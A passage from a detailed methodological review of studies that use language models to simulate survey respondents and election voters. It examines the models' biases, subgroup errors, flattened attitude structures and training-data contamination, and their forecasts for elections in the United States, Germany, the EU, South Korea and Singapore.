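However, the GPT-3 studies don't show that a base model would have passed the tests by Bisbee and colleagues. Argyle and colleagues measured associations between two answers at a time, without holding other traits constant. Their interview study also used a base model, yet its vote predictions were badly wrong. Cummins got very uneven results when he repeated that study with newer models, presenting the traits as an interview, a narrative profile or a list. GPT-3's success on votes is therefore weak evidence that a chat model can simulate how respondents rate groups from 0 to 100, which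 is closer to how most people use these models now.

### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that models gave strongly biased answers with little variation on each topic, and that the direction of the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next. They call this pattern machine bias. Researchers could measure and correct for errors that always leaned toward the same social group, but Boelaert and colleagues argue that these errors are less predictable.

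The preprint of *Machine Bias* contrasts it with two other accounts. One holds that models represent the population fairly well, and the other that they consistently express the views of particular social groups. An invented example shows the difference:

| | People under 30 | People over 65 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for policy A | 70% | 40% | 68% |
| Support for policy B | 60% | 30% | 32% |
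| Support for policy C | 35% | 55% | 90% |

The model's answers seem to match the opinions of young people on policy A, older people on policy B, and neither group on policy C. A researcher who looked only at policy A would conclude that the model is biased toward the young, and correcting for that would make the estimate for policy B worse.

Other evidence suggests a consistent lean. When Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as an ordinary American without stating a party, its ratings of most groups were closer to real Democrats' ratings than to Republicans'. The two findings can both be true if a moderate political lean adds to larger errors that vary by question. *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?*, the abstract of an April 2024 talk on the same research, describes machine bias as the dominant part of the error, not all of it. Given the date of the talk, at least the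 original evidence comes from models of early 2024 or before, so the balance between the two kinds of error may have changed.

### Attitudes that fit together too well

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared how answers to 52 attitude questions relate to each other in 28 models and in the 2024 General Social Survey. It measured how much of the variation in all the answers could be explained by a single underlying scale, such as one from liberal to conservative. A single scale explained substantially more of the variation in the simulated data than in the human data, so it was easier to predict a simulated respondent's views from their view on one issue than it was for a real person.

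When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the traits in the backstory, the links between attitudes weakened far more in the simulated data than in the human data. This suggests that the models derived many of a respondent's attitudes from the same few traits. The simulated data also lacked some weaker patterns that cut across the main scale, such as being liberal on some subjects and conservative on others.

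Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss of variety in Europe. They estimated how many independent dimensions would account for the answers to their 15 questions. The estimate would be 15 if the answers were all unrelated and 1 if they all followed from a single position. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) relates such findings to political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected and that politically engaged people have more consistent views. People who write about politics online are probably more engaged than average, so a model trained on their text might learn stronger connections between opinions than exist in the general public. Training on survey answers may not be enough to correct this.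 The same paper cites a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which neither backstories nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey.

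## Which groups and questions are simulated badly

Silicon samples are less accurate for some people than for others. In 2026, the Pew Research Center published its own test of polls simulated with digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A separate chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

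Verasight reported errors for particular groups and questions in its national tests of 2025 and 2026. The company sells surveys of humans, so it benefits when simulations do poorly. However, it published its prompts, and in the latest of these tests it tried to build the strongest simulation it could.

### Black adults and other small groups

The first test in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) simulated 1,500 adults whom Verasight had surveyed in June 2025. Each prompt described one adult by age, gender, race, education, income, state, region, ideology and party, and asked for the single most likely answer. On approval of Donald Trump, the simulated share for each answer option was off by 4 to 23 percentage points on average, depending on the OpenAI model. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5.

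Even with GPT-4o-mini, the errors were much larger in some groups than in the whole sample. The table shows the share who disapproved of Trump.

| Group | Survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 60% |
| Black adults | 70% | 85% |
| Youngest adults | 68% | 76% |
| Adults of "other" race | 60% | 40% |

Black adults' disapproval of Trump was 15 points above average in the survey and 25 points above average in the simulation. Morris describes this exaggeration as pushing Black respondents toward left-wing positions. For people of "other" race, in the last row, the model reversed the difference instead of exaggerating it. They disapproved slightly more than average in the survey but far less than average in the simulation.

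The average error for racial and age groups was 8 points. A follow-up report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), puts the subgroup error of the same test above 10 points, and Verasight later reported errors of up to 30 points in the smallest groups. Some of that is noise in the human survey. For a group of 20 respondents, half of whom approve of Trump, the survey's margin of error is about 22 points. The error for Black adults is harder to attribute to noise. They make up roughly an eighth of American adults, so a sample of 1,500 would include about 180 of them, and the margin of error for a share of 70% would be about 7 points.

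### Adding more information

The follow-up report tested whether the model had too little information about each person. Morris and colleagues added records of whether each respondent had voted in a 2024 primary and in the general election, as well as the respondent's opinion of Trump's tariffs. They also switched to GPT-5 and told it to reason step by step about every trait.

The results did not improve consistently, and a different combination of model and inputs worked best on each of three questions. Of the four combinations, the one that came within one point of the survey on voting for Congress was the worst on Trump approval. On immigration, the error was 11.3 points even with GPT-5 and all the added information. That question offered only two answers, a path to legal status or deportation for most undocumented immigrants, so overestimating one share by 11.3 points meant underestimating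 the other by the same amount, and the margin between them was off by more than 22 points.

The added information made the simulated answers match individual respondents' answers more often, but it did not correct the totals. Similarly, when Morris put 50 other people's backstories and real answers into the prompt in the first test, the average topline error rose from 4 points to 6. A researcher who chose a set-up by its accuracy on a recent election could easily pick one that does badly on other political questions.

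### Simulated partisans

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, published in June 2026, Morris, Leff and Enns built a simulated population instead of copying survey respondents. They took the demographic traits of 1,000 adult citizens from census records, then used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and main source of news. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a backstory with these details for each person, and it generated a probability for every answer to 16 political questions. They then averaged these probabilities over the population. Verasight calls the simulated people digital twins, but only their demographic traits come from a real person.

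The average topline error was 6.6 points. Errors were mostly in the high single digits within racial and age groups, and from 7.6 to 9.6 points within educational groups. They were larger within party groups, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Party groups are usually large in polls, so their results should be among the more reliable. Sampling noise can't be the main cause of these errors, because the human figures came from thousands of interviews per party. Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 lowered the topline error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points and left the party errors at around 11.

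Pew singles out Republicans as badly simulated, but in Verasight's test the errors were slightly larger for Democrats. Bisbee and colleagues had found that ChatGPT's unprompted opinions were closer to those of Democrats, so larger errors for Republicans would be unsurprising. Verasight's result may instead come from how the simulated population was built.

### Exaggerated or compressed differences

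Pew found that simulation exaggerates differences between groups, but in Verasight's June 2026 test it understated the differences between the parties. Simulated Democrats were less left-leaning than real Democrats, simulated Republicans were less right-leaning than real Republicans, and both groups' answers were too close to an even split.

One possible reason is the answer format. Verasight's 2025 tests recorded a single answer per person, and asking for the most likely one can make a group that splits 60/40 look unanimous. The 2026 test averaged stated probabilities, which counts the minority but can understate how one-sided a group is. If 95% of Democrats disapprove of Trump and the model gives each simulated Democrat an 85% chance of disapproving, the simulated group is 10 points too close to the middle. The change of format could therefore turn exaggeration into compression. Asking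 for the single most likely answer would tend to produce nearly universal answers like those in Pew's test, but they don't prove that Pew used that format, because a model can also state probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

The format does not explain why the compression affected only some groups. Morris and colleagues report that simulated Black voters, young people and college graduates, three groups that lean Democratic, were not pulled toward an even split, which they call paradoxical. If GPT-5.4 had simply given probabilities too close to even for every group, these groups should have moved toward the middle too.

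The predicted traits offer a better explanation. Verasight says separate models predicted party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographic and geographic traits, without using the other political traits. People could therefore be given combinations that are rare in reality, such as a Democrat who voted for Trump. Random silicon sampling has the same weakness because it draws each trait separately.

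For example, suppose a group of people have identical demographics, half are Democrats and half are Republicans, and 95% of each party voted for its own candidate. Suppose also that the language model is perfectly accurate, and gives Democrats who voted for Kamala Harris a 5% chance of approving of Trump, Republicans who voted for Trump a 95% chance, and anyone whose party and vote conflict a 50% chance.

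| | Real combinations | Party and vote predicted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who approve | 7% | 27.5% |
| Republicans who approve | 93% | 72.5% |
| Everyone who approves | 50% | 50% |

Predicting party and vote separately cuts the gap between the parties from about 86 points to 45, even if the language model makes no errors. Differences by race, age and education remain, because the statistical models used those traits to predict both party and vote. Verasight found this pattern. The prompt may have strengthened the effect by having GPT-5.4 consider whether each person's 2024 vote confirmed or complicated the signal from their party.

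Morris and colleagues found that the overall shares for the predicted traits were off by 3.6 points on average, and they attribute the remaining 3.0 points of the 6.6-point error to the language model. But overall shares can be correct even when the traits are combined wrongly, as in the example above, where the shares of Democrats and Trump voters are exactly right. The subtraction is also doubtful, because errors from two sources can offset each other. A direct test would give GPT-5.4 the recorded party and vote of real respondents and again ask for probabilities. If the gap between the parties then widened, the predicted traits had narrowed it.

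The errors also vary by topic. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions, they erased differences in access to services and other everyday experiences and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

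The Pew and Verasight results are therefore mostly compatible. Single answers can explain much of the exaggeration, but the narrowed gap between the parties in Verasight's results probably comes more from mismatched traits than from averaged probabilities. Researchers cannot correct either distortion by shrinking or stretching every difference by the same amount.

### When ignoring the group works better

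Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This baseline is hard to beat because most groups are fairly close to the average on most questions. Suppose 50% of all adults and 60% of a certain group support a policy. Predictions of 50% and 70% for the group are both off by 10 points, so a model that doubles every difference from the average does no better than one that ignores the groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues had found that further-trained models exaggerated differences by about that much.

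This baseline, like the averages that Ahn and colleagues used, is available only after people have answered the question. A researcher who already has the average could use it to correct the model's overall level and then check whether the simulated differences add anything.

Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models sometimes distorted the same group's answers to the same question in different ways, much as ChatGPT had exaggerated hostility between the parties and Falcon had understated it.

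### Descriptions from the outside

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) suggest two reasons for this. First, most online text does not state who wrote it, and when a phrase such as "a Black woman" or "a blind person" does appear, someone outside the group may well have written it. A model prompted with that phrase may therefore repeat what outsiders say about the group. Second, training rewards a model for assigning high probability to common continuations, so less common views within a group can disappear from its answers.

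Researchers compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. Some participants wrote free-text answers as members of a group, and people outside the group wrote what they thought a member would say. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. The researchers also tested for flattening and found that the models' answers varied less than those of real group members.

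Replacing an explicit label with a name common in the group reduced the first problem but did not eliminate it, and a higher temperature did the same for the second. The study used open-ended answers and a single stated identity, so it does not give an error in percentage points for a survey with a ten-trait backstory. Its findings could plausibly explain Verasight's result for Black adults. Political writing often treats Black Americans as a Democratic bloc, and a model that repeats this description would understate how many of them approve of a Republican president. This explanation fits less well for people of "other" race, whom the model made too favorable to Trump. That label contains very little information, so the party, state and income in the backstory may have had more influence.

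Outsiders' descriptions of a group in the training text also help explain why a simulation can convince a researcher from outside that group. The researcher shares many of the assumptions in the text and may mistake a stereotype for a typical member.

### Errors by question

In Verasight's reports, Morris and colleagues give the average error per answer option, which makes questions with many options look easier to simulate because each option holds a smaller share of the answers. The last column below instead gives the share of misplaced answers (the total variation distance), which is the average error multiplied by the number of options and divided by two.

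| Question, June 2026 test | Average error per option | Misplaced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump approval | 2.1 | 3% |
| Military operations against Iran | 4.6 | 7% |
| More parties in Congress | 5.2 | 8% |
| Pardons for January 6 | 5.4 | 8% |
| High-skill immigration | 4.1 | 10% |
| Likelihood of voting | 4.3 | 11% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 | 13% |
| Tariffs | 5.3 | 13% |
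| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 | 14% |
| Direction of the country | 7.8 | 16% |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 | 16% |
| Taxes on corporations and high incomes | 6.1 | 18% |
| Taxes or social spending | 11.0 | 22% |
| Voting for a new party | 10.1 | 25% |
| Having heard of the strike in Venezuela | 12.8 | 32% |

Some questions rank differently on the two measures. High-skill immigration has the third-lowest error per option but only the sixth-lowest share of misplaced answers. Questions with five or six options also give a model more ways to be slightly wrong, such as "somewhat support" instead of "strongly support", so 13% on tariffs may be a milder failure than 13% on statehood. The two best results are about as close as a second human poll of 1,000 people would be, while a third of the answers on awareness of the Venezuelan strike are misplaced.

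"Don't know" answers were a separate problem in the earlier tests. When Morris asked in June 2025 about limiting local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, 28% of people were in favor, 43% preferred to keep the rules and 29% didn't know. GPT-4o-mini's simulated respondents split 59% to 41% in favor, and none of them was unsure. The error remains when the unsure people are left out, because only 39% of the rest favored the change.

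The prompt in the June 2026 test specified how common "don't know" answers should be, for example 18% to 35% on obscure policies and 2% to 5% on presidential approval. This is sensible if the aim is an accurate total, but it means that an accurate share of "don't know" answers partly reflects what the researchers already knew about polls. A researcher studying an unfamiliar topic would have to guess the right range.

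#### Beyond politics

In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit survey questions. It put the questions to 2,000 adults and simulated the same people's answers with GPT-5.2. The backstories given to the model included how each person had voted in 2024. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* that the average error was 14.5 points per answer option across 52 single-answer questions. The error was lowest for politics, at 12.1, and highest for health care, at 23.4. An earlier Verasight simulation of questions on brand awareness and new products was also much less accurate than its political ones.

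The averages for whole topics hide large differences between questions.

| Question, December 2025 survey | Average error per option |
|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 |
| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 |
| Responsibility for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| Whether customer service is getting better or worse | 27 |
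| Whether workers who know AI are safer from losing their jobs | 29 |
| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Whether employers respect online degrees equally | 33 |

A person's party helps predict their view of capitalism, but hardly helps predict whether a doctor once treated them badly. A careful forecaster with no useful information about individuals could still estimate how common bad medical care is overall. A lack of individual detail therefore can't fully explain the errors of around 30 points; the model also badly misjudged how common these answers are overall.

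The model simulated answers to multiple-answer questions so badly that Morris and Leff left those questions out of their 14.5-point average error. The simulated respondents never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of human respondents had chosen. Doudkin had found the same problem with other surveys, so the average probably understates the error for a typical market-research questionnaire.

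Morris and Leff also fitted a line to the human and simulated shares for each option and found a slope of 0.82. They read this as a tendency toward more even distributions when the model is uncertain, but a slope below 1 can also come from choosing the wrong answer with too much confidence. For example, suppose people split 70/30 on each of three questions, and a model's simulated respondents all choose the majority's option on two questions and the minority's on the third. The average simulated share is then 67% for options that 70% of people chose and 33% for those that 30% chose. This gives a slope of 0.83, although every simulated result is unanimous. Telling the two explanations apart requires data on the spread of simulated answers to each question.

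### Do published polls supply the answers?

Morris and colleagues point out that pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, which models can learn from. On this view, silicon samples work on questions that pollsters have already put to people. The zoning question fits this explanation, since few pollsters had asked it before GPT-4o-mini's training ended. So does the Venezuelan strike, which took place after GPT-5.4's training.

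However, the two questions simulated most accurately in the June 2026 test, presidential approval and congressional vote, are also the ones that party predicts most easily. Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in both. A model given all three traits could get close using only rough information about which party supports the president, without any memory of earlier polls. Verasight did not compare its simulation with a regression on those traits.

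Questions for which the two explanations predict different results are more useful. The training text is unlikely to have included published polls about the nonexistent "Trump Land" theme park, yet the error on that question was only 3.8 points. The recorded 2024 vote probably explains most of that accuracy. Pollsters have asked for years about single-payer health care and statehood for Washington, DC, but 16% and 13% of the simulated answers, respectively, were misplaced. Published polls therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for an accurate result.

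Party alone isn't enough to predict answers either. Although deportation divides the parties sharply, the simulation still misplaced 14% of the answers. The question asked about deporting all undocumented immigrants, regardless of how long they had lived in the country or whether they had committed other crimes. People who favor deportation in general may hesitate at that wording, and their party doesn't show which deportations they would support. Mismatches between party and vote in the simulated population could also have added to the error.

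These comparisons rest on a handful of questions with different wordings and numbers of options. A better test would compare errors within pairs of questions on which the parties are equally far apart, one often polled and one never polled. It would also include questions on which opinion has shifted since the model was trained, because a model that repeats old polls should err toward the old result.

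Attempts to supply the missing information had mixed results. When Morris and colleagues put current news into each prompt, most estimates got worse because the simulated respondents' answers converged on the national picture in the news. In an optional version of the test, they had a model research each question and estimate the national result, then moved the simulated total halfway toward that estimate. This helped on difficult questions about recent events, but part of the result then came from a forecast of public opinion made without simulated respondents.

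Even voting intentions are harder to simulate when the target is an actual result in one state. In 14 Senate races in November 2026, simulated polls missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

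## Predicting elections the model has not seen, and voters outside the United States

Most tests of silicon samples use elections that were over before the model's training ended, so the training text may include the results, exit polls and many articles about who voted for whom. Researchers call this training-data contamination. It can make a silicon sample look accurate even if the model cannot predict votes.

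### Why a past election proves little

Contamination can affect the results for groups as well as the total. Exit polls break the vote down by race, age, education and party, and news sites publish the tables. Suppose an exit poll shows that 90% of one group and 40% of another voted Democratic, and a model has learned both figures. Backstories from the two groups will then produce the right share for each, and weighting those shares by group size will produce the right total. The simulation will pass tests at both levels for that election, but it will fail at the next one if either group's vote shifts.

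Models do not always use election results they were probably trained on. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections in which language models wrote some or all of the voters' backstories. The simulated vote drifted to the left of the real one similarly in all three years, although the first two results were presumably in the training text. A good match with a past election could come from memory, so it is less informative than a bad match, which occurs even though the model may have been trained on the result.

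### What a clean test needs

An out-of-sample test avoids contamination by using a result that did not exist during the model's training. All training, including fine-tuning, has to end before the election, and the model can't search the web during the test. The researchers also have to fix their forecast before they know the result. Otherwise they might keep whichever prompt fits it, even without meaning to. They also need polls from the same date as the forecast for comparison, because whether a five-point error is good or poor depends on how far the polls missed.

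GPT-3's 2020 result meets only the first of these conditions. Argyle and colleagues saw in it "the possibility" of using GPT-3 to understand people outside its training text, but they ran the test after the election and did not compare GPT-3 with polls. GPT-3 put Trump's share six points too high, even though it did not have to predict who would turn out.

### Verasight's Senate test

Verasight's test of 14 competitive Senate races in November 2026 comes much closer to the standard. The researchers started with a population table of 21 million cells, which they adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's national figures for party identification in 2026. They drew 1,000 simulated voters per state from this table and had GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, give the probabilities of each person's vote. They froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day. After the election, they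 compared the forecasts with polling averages from the date of the freeze and with the returns The New York Times had reported by November 5, two days after the election.

Their main measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the margin between the two parties:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ_i (forecast margin_i − actual margin_i)² ]

Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
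|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the margin | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error left after removing the lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared RMSE is the squared average lean plus the variance of the errors around it. About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the simulation and the polls comes from the simulation's larger lean. Without that lean, the simulation would have ranked the states almost as well as the polls did. Drawing only 1,000 simulated voters per state may have added up to three points of random error to each margin, which a larger sample would reduce.

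The errors were largest among young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. These people have no firm party loyalty or recent vote for the model to rely on. If they moved toward the Democrats after 2024, a simulation anchored to the 2024 results would come out too Republican. The polls also leaned too Republican, so part of the error may instead reflect voters who changed their minds in the last five weeks.

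Fourteen races are too few to establish how much worse the simulation is. If the errors were independent, an RMSE from 14 races would have a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value, or about 1.6 points for the simulation. A national swing affects all the races at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference in winners called is only one race.

The preliminary returns are a smaller concern because both forecasts are scored against them, so late-counted votes would shift both average errors equally. The simulation would have the smaller average lean only if those votes moved the margins almost five points toward the Republicans.

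Verasight has a commercial interest, but it could do little to bias the comparison because the forecast was frozen and the election returns are public. The company had more freedom in designing the simulation, and another team might build a better one. The simulation also relied on human data for its mix of past votes and party identification, which should have helped it, so the result does not test what GPT-6-sol could do alone.

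#### Differences between groups

Verasight also compared its simulated groups with the CNN Voter Poll. The correlation was 0.79, so the simulation mostly got the direction of the differences right, but it made them too small. Correlation doesn't measure whether the size of the differences is right. If three groups have real margins of +40, 0 and −40 points and simulated margins of +20, 0 and −20, the correlation is 1 although every gap is half its true size. Verasight's national test in June had also understated the gap between the parties.

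The comparison for groups is less independent than the one with election returns. Verasight (2026) reports that CNN is one of six news organizations that pooled resources for The Voter Poll by SSRS in 2025, and the company describes itself as a primary contributor of data to the 2026 edition. If CNN's figures come from that poll, as the name suggests, they include some of Verasight's own interviews.

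### A House forecast in the same election

In *Polling Without People* (*PS: Political Science & Politics*, 2026), Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues simulated voters in the 2026 US House elections and tried to make them answer more as people do. They drew on research into how people understand a survey question, recall relevant information and settle on an answer. Each simulated voter had a biography and memories of important events, and some also received news. The model then worked through questions about turnout and candidate choice in stages. The researchers used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to turn one week of simulated answers into national and district estimates.

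The simulation gave the Democrats a national lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The researchers compared it with polls because they were writing during the campaign, before the result was known. The simulation would be right only if the polls understated the Democratic lead by ten points. The Senate polls in Verasight's test did understate the Democrats, but by an average of only 3.8 points.

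The richer simulated voters were more Democratic than those with only demographic traits. Jonaitis and colleagues call this the correct direction because the polls were also more Democratic than the simpler simulation. But the richer simulation overshot the polls by ten points, so it was closer to them only if the simpler one had put the Republicans ahead by more than 1.3 points.

The team also randomly assigned simulated voters either to form a judgment from news or to retrieve one without news. Those with news gave the Democrats a larger lead, though the difference was very uncertain. The researchers say their comparisons do not isolate the effect of each component or establish how well the method predicts elections.

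The two simulations of 2026 erred in opposite directions, one toward the Republicans and the other, judged by the polls, toward the Democrats, so a forecaster can't fix a silicon sample by subtracting a standard left-wing bias. The races, models and populations all differed, so it's unclear which of them caused the errors to diverge.

### Germany's 2017 election

Outside the United States, even a past election can be hard to reproduce. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, simulated 1,905 voters from the German Longitudinal Election Study, the German counterpart of the ANES. They chose the 2017 election because it fell within GPT-3.5's training period, reasoning that if the model failed there, it could not be expected to do well on later elections.

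Each German-language backstory gave the person's demographic traits, religiosity, left-right position, party identification and its strength, and views on immigration and income inequality. GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about the person's vote five times at a temperature of 0.9. Only 46% of its answers matched the reported vote. Naming the Christian Democrats every time would have matched about a third, which was roughly their share of the vote in 2017.

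The simulated shares for the two largest parties were close to the survey's, but GPT-3.5 produced too many Green voters, Left voters and non-voters, and too few voters for the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD. The researchers also fitted a regression to the same traits and compared its predictions with GPT-3.5's using the F1 score, which falls when a method misses a party's voters or wrongly assigns others to it. For the FDP and the AfD, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.3 and the regression above 0.5. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to these same respondents, but its scores show that the backstories contained information GPT-3.5 did not use.

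GPT-3.5 relied mostly on party identification. This worked for people who identify with the party they vote for, but only half of FDP and AfD voters do. In both the survey and the simulation, people who wanted to limit immigration were less likely to vote Green, but they were more likely to vote for the AfD only in the survey.

### The 2024 European Parliament election

A later study, *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2024), was a cleaner test. It asked models to predict the votes of about 26,000 people in all 27 European Union countries. The backstories came from a 2023 survey and included ideology, interest in politics and views of the EU, but not party identification. Each prompt listed the main parties in the person's country and asked whether the person would vote, and for whom.

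The team collected GPT's predictions before the European elections. LMU Munich's June 12 notice, *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024), reports that the predictions were far from both the polls and the results.

In a 2025 presentation, von der Heyde and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, while actual turnout averaged 49%. The model identified the winning party in 11 of 27 countries, and its average error in party vote shares was between 7 and 15 percentage points.

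Such errors are larger than they seem when many parties compete. Suppose three parties win 30%, 25% and 15% of the vote and six others win 5% each. A forecast that gives all nine an equal share requires only a list of the parties, and it is off by about 8 points per party on average. A simulation with a similar error adds little to that list.

The predictions were even worse when the prompts included only demographic traits. Llama 3.1 made errors similar to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The much smaller Mistral 7B couldn't complete the task and often replied that the vote was difficult to predict.

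### South Korea

*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) simulated six South Korean elections from 2017 to 2025 with prompts in Korean. Each simulation had 5,000 voters, with traits taken from census records and ideology from social surveys. Almost half the voters were moderates.

With a simple prompt, 97% of the simulated moderates voted for progressive candidates. Kang then described the parties' positions, stated that moderates might vote for either side, and told the model to reason as the voter and not as an AI. The share fell to 59%, and the average error per candidate fell from 36.8 to 7.1 points. With these changes, the simulation picked the winner of all three presidential elections. But the 2022 margin was 0.73 points, much smaller than the simulation's average error of 2.1 points per candidate, so picking that winner involved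 some luck.

The simulation first gave Ahn Cheol-soo, a third candidate in 2017, 0.9% of the vote. After Kang rewrote the description of the race, his share rose to 18.8%, close to the 21% he actually won. The model could evidently simulate support for him, but not with the first prompt. However, Kang made this change years after the election, and a forecaster working in advance would not have known which description to trust.

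Regional differences were also too small in the simulated parliamentary elections. The simulation underestimated support for the dominant party in both North Gyeongsang, a conservative stronghold in the southeast, and South Jeolla, a progressive stronghold in the southwest.

### Singapore

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested attitudes instead of votes. They used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey from 14 background traits, which did not include party or ideology. They simulated each respondent 30 times, and each simulation answered 8 questions about immigration and 19 about whether acts such as tax evasion or divorce are justifiable.

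The table shows some of the model's average answers when it completed the whole questionnaire in one call. Higher numbers mean a more favorable view of immigration or a more accepting view of the act.

| Question | Scale | Survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fills important jobs | 0–2 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Immigration gives refugees asylum | 0–2 | 0.52 | 1.30 |
| Wrongly claiming benefits | 1–10 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
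| Divorce | 1–10 | 4.14 | 6.24 |
| Euthanasia | 1–10 | 4.06 | 4.10 |

The average error across all 27 questions was 0.37 standard deviations, but two of the averages in the table are at the end of the scale. Practically every simulated Singaporean agreed that immigration fills important jobs and condemned benefit fraud completely, while real Singaporeans differ among themselves on both. Individual simulated answers matched the real respondent's about 40% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing on the three-option immigration questions.

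Splitting the questionnaire into separate calls, the more common practice, doubled the cost from about $302 to $604 and raised the average error slightly, to 0.40 standard deviations. This suggests that asking the questions separately is not worth the extra money, at least for this survey. The results do not show that GPT-5.4 does worse in Singapore than it would in the United States, where backstories without political traits also perform poorly.

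### What naming the country does

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) asked which parts of a backstory help a model reproduce differences between countries. The study covers 42 questions and 30 countries in the European Social Survey, with 685 simulated respondents per country. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. The table shows the median correlation for Qwen 2.5-7B.

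| Source of the country averages | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| The same traits and the country's name | 0.52 |
| The country's name alone | 0.52 |
| All 20 traits, including country | 0.44 |
| Average of neighboring countries, no model | 0.55 |

The whole improvement came from naming the country. Adding political or socioeconomic traits to the short backstory lowered the correlation. Wang concludes that the name triggers a general assumption about the country that details about the respondent do not change.

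To check this, Wang changed the country in the full backstory to a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On questions with an ordinary answer scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong name. The model clearly used the name, but its answers under a wrong name didn't closely match the named country either, probably because other traits still indicated the real one.

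Some correlations were strongly negative. The correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, so the model ranked the most accepting countries as the least accepting. The survey uses 1 for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers. The model apparently treated higher numbers as more agreement, a formatting problem that a researcher could easily have mistaken for a lack of information about Europe. When Wang stated in words what the two ends of the scale meant, naming the country improved the ranking on 8 of 10 such reversed questions, instead of making it worse.

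Even a median correlation of 0.52 is less impressive given that averaging the neighboring countries' existing survey results (last row of the table) ranked the countries about as well. Those averages also came closer to the true ones on 41 of 42 questions.

Within countries, the simulated answers also barely matched individuals' real answers, correlating with them at less than 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a regression on five demographic traits. The two models in the study, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, are small. With larger models and much longer profiles, Suchecki and Florès found higher correlations in the same survey, though not within single countries. Their simulated answers depended less on country than the real answers did, so how much a country's name affects the answers seems to depend on what else the prompt contains.

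### Why results abroad are worse

One common explanation is that models' training data contains less text about other countries. Von der Heyde and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5% of online content is in German, compared with over 50% in English. In the European Parliament test, GPT-4 Turbo did better in Western countries with widely used languages than in Eastern European countries with Slavic languages.

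For turnout, this pattern has a simpler explanation. Predicted turnout varied less between countries than actual turnout did, so the errors were bound to be larger where few people voted. The less accurate vote-share predictions in Eastern Europe fit the original explanation better, but party systems there also differ in ways that could make votes harder to predict. Wang's results are mixed. The correlation between the 42 simulated average answers for each country and the real ones was lowest in Bulgaria (0.69) but highest in Finland (0.91), whose main language has few speakers.

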